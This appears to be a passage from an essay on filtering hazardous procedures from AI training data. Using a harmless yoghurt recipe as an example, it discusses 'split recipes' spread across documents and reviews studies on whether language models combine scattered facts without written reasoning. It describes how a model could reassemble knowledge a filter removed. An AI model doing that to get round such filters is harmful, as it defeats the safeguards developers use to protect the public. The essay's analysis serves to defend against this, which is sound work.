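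Screeners can make fewer checks by starting from a known recipe and searching for its parts. Checking a million documents for the seven rubric topics takes only seven million checks. This would find all three yoghurt texts, but also every pudding recipe that heats milk to 185°F, and it works only for procedures the screeners already know. They would then have to choose what to remove. Under the keystone principle, removing one part should be enough, as long as they remove it everywhere. This would fail for yoghurt, because the facts are in countless cookbooks, but it might work for an unusual procedure that depends on one rare detail.

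Judging smaller units, as Rathi and Radford do, spares more harmless text but creates more split recipes. If a filter judges each paragraph separately, even an ordinary recipe that runs over three paragraphs is a split recipe. Quist describes a similar disagreement over classified documents. The US Defense Department marked the classification of each paragraph, but the Energy Department did not do this for its nuclear secrets, partly because what a paragraph reveals depends on the paragraphs around it.

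Privacy researchers call the underlying problem the mosaic effect, in which small pieces of information reveal more together than separately. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how harmless details about a person, combined across sources and over time, can support conclusions that no single source would. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies AI agents that do research using both a company's private files and the web, and measures what an outsider could learn from an agent's combined searches. This kind of test is practical because all the searches come from one agent, whereas nobody is similarly placed to see the baking page, the shopping column and the manual as one series.

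### Whether AI models combine scattered facts

An AI model in training does read all three, but whether it combines them has been an active question since *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which examined whether a model could reconstruct knowledge that a developer had removed from its training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". No document identified the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. Afterwards, the model could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food. The ability was unreliable, but GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5.

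That experiment gave the model thousands of clues to one fact, whereas each document in a split recipe supplies a different link in a chain. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. Models that had to answer immediately did no better than chance, although they had learned both facts perfectly, but they did well when they could write out their reasoning first.

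The model could also answer immediately when both facts had been in the same training document, or when one was a real fact it had learned in its original training. In the second case, accuracy was about 20%. This matters for split recipes because most of the missing pieces would be real facts.

Newer models can chain more facts without writing anything down. The table combines 2026 results from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* and from *ImplicitHop*, by Detkov, Karish and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, so small differences between their results mean little.

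| Test | Models | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, from memory | GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | near chance |
| Greenblatt, from memory | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | near chance |
| Detkov and colleagues, from memory | three open models | 37–64% | between the two | 12% or less |
| Detkov and colleagues, facts in the prompt | the same three | 100% | 94% or more | 81% for the model Kimi |

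Subramani estimates in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can chain about four or five facts without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question led from a city to its airport, then to the inventor the airport is named after, and then to a chemical element. Astra was right every time when the question named the city, and 20% of the time when it had to work out the city from Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol was right 30% and 0% of the time. The test was informal and used 24 home-made questions, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all of them.

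The limits in these studies offer little protection against split recipes, because they apply mostly to models that are not allowed to write out their reasoning, and ordinary users have no reason to forbid it. A model with a search tool can also find the texts and put them in its prompt, and even the open models combined two facts every time when both were in the prompt.

Combining three texts into a yoghurt recipe may also be easier than answering these chained questions. In a chain, the model needs the first answer before it can look up the second. For a recipe, it can recall the milk temperature, the amount of starter and the incubation time separately, then put them in order. Greenblatt found that models were somewhat better at adding up several separately recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same length. But none of these questions tests whether a model would recognise that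 a bread-proofing manual is relevant to yoghurt, or notice that an assembled procedure doesn't work.

### Whether more training documents make it worse

A larger collection is more likely to contain every piece, and is also likely to contain many versions of each. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* describes research in which models memorised information by piecing together similar but non-identical texts. Deleting exact duplicates would not prevent that.

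The arrangement of training documents also matters. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them on questions that each required more than one article. Llama 3.2 3B answered 56.7% of one set of questions correctly when trained on each article separately, and 68.6% when trained on two to four related articles together. Larger groups tended to worsen the models' recall of individual articles. The models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, which is closer to ordinary use than a test that demands an immediate answer. Developers who group related documents to improve a model may therefore also put the parts of split recipes side by side.

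Small experiments can be misleading about what larger models can do. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the ability to combine two facts without written reasoning barely emerged even in the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about half as much text. Their finding that the models lacked hazardous knowledge is good evidence about models of that size, but weak evidence about whether a much larger model could reconstruct what the filter removed.

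However, none of these studies trained a capable model on a deliberately split procedure and tested whether it could write out the whole procedure. That experiment would be easy to run safely with an invented recipe for an invented food, and it would be more informative than further tests that use questions about film directors.

### Failures that better guidelines could repair

The court record is the easiest case to fix. Annotators would agree on a score of 5 if a rule told them to count a step regardless of who performed it or what tense it is written in. But a filter using this rule would also remove more history, journalism and legal records.

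For warnings, annotators could turn each "do not" into "do" before scoring. The yoghurt warning would then have ordered steps and a condition, but that is only two features, well short of the five required. Catching it would also require a lower threshold or a rule that some details are decisive. Either change would catch many ordinary warning labels, adding to the safety data sheets that filters already remove by mistake.

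Guidelines can settle whether the outline counts as usable instructions by naming the reference reader and stating how many failed attempts are reasonable. To judge the lone number, annotators would need a list of decisive values, which only specialists could write. For a real hazard, that list would itself be dangerous, so ordinary annotators might never see it.

For the faulty recipe, the guidelines need a rule on whether to keep patent law's presumption that a detailed procedure works. Keeping it seems better for hazardous text, because readers can correct a wrong number and annotators cannot safely test the procedure.

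The tests can be only partly fixed for pointers, which are passages that direct the reader to another source. Guidelines could give pointers a separate label and require a reviewer to score the source instead. This works while the source is available, but its owner can change the page after the review.

No guideline can help an annotator identify a split recipe from a single passage. Judged alone, the baking page about scalding milk is correctly labeled harmless, and so is the lone number when the faulty recipe is elsewhere on the web. In both cases, the missing information is in other documents, some of which may not exist yet.
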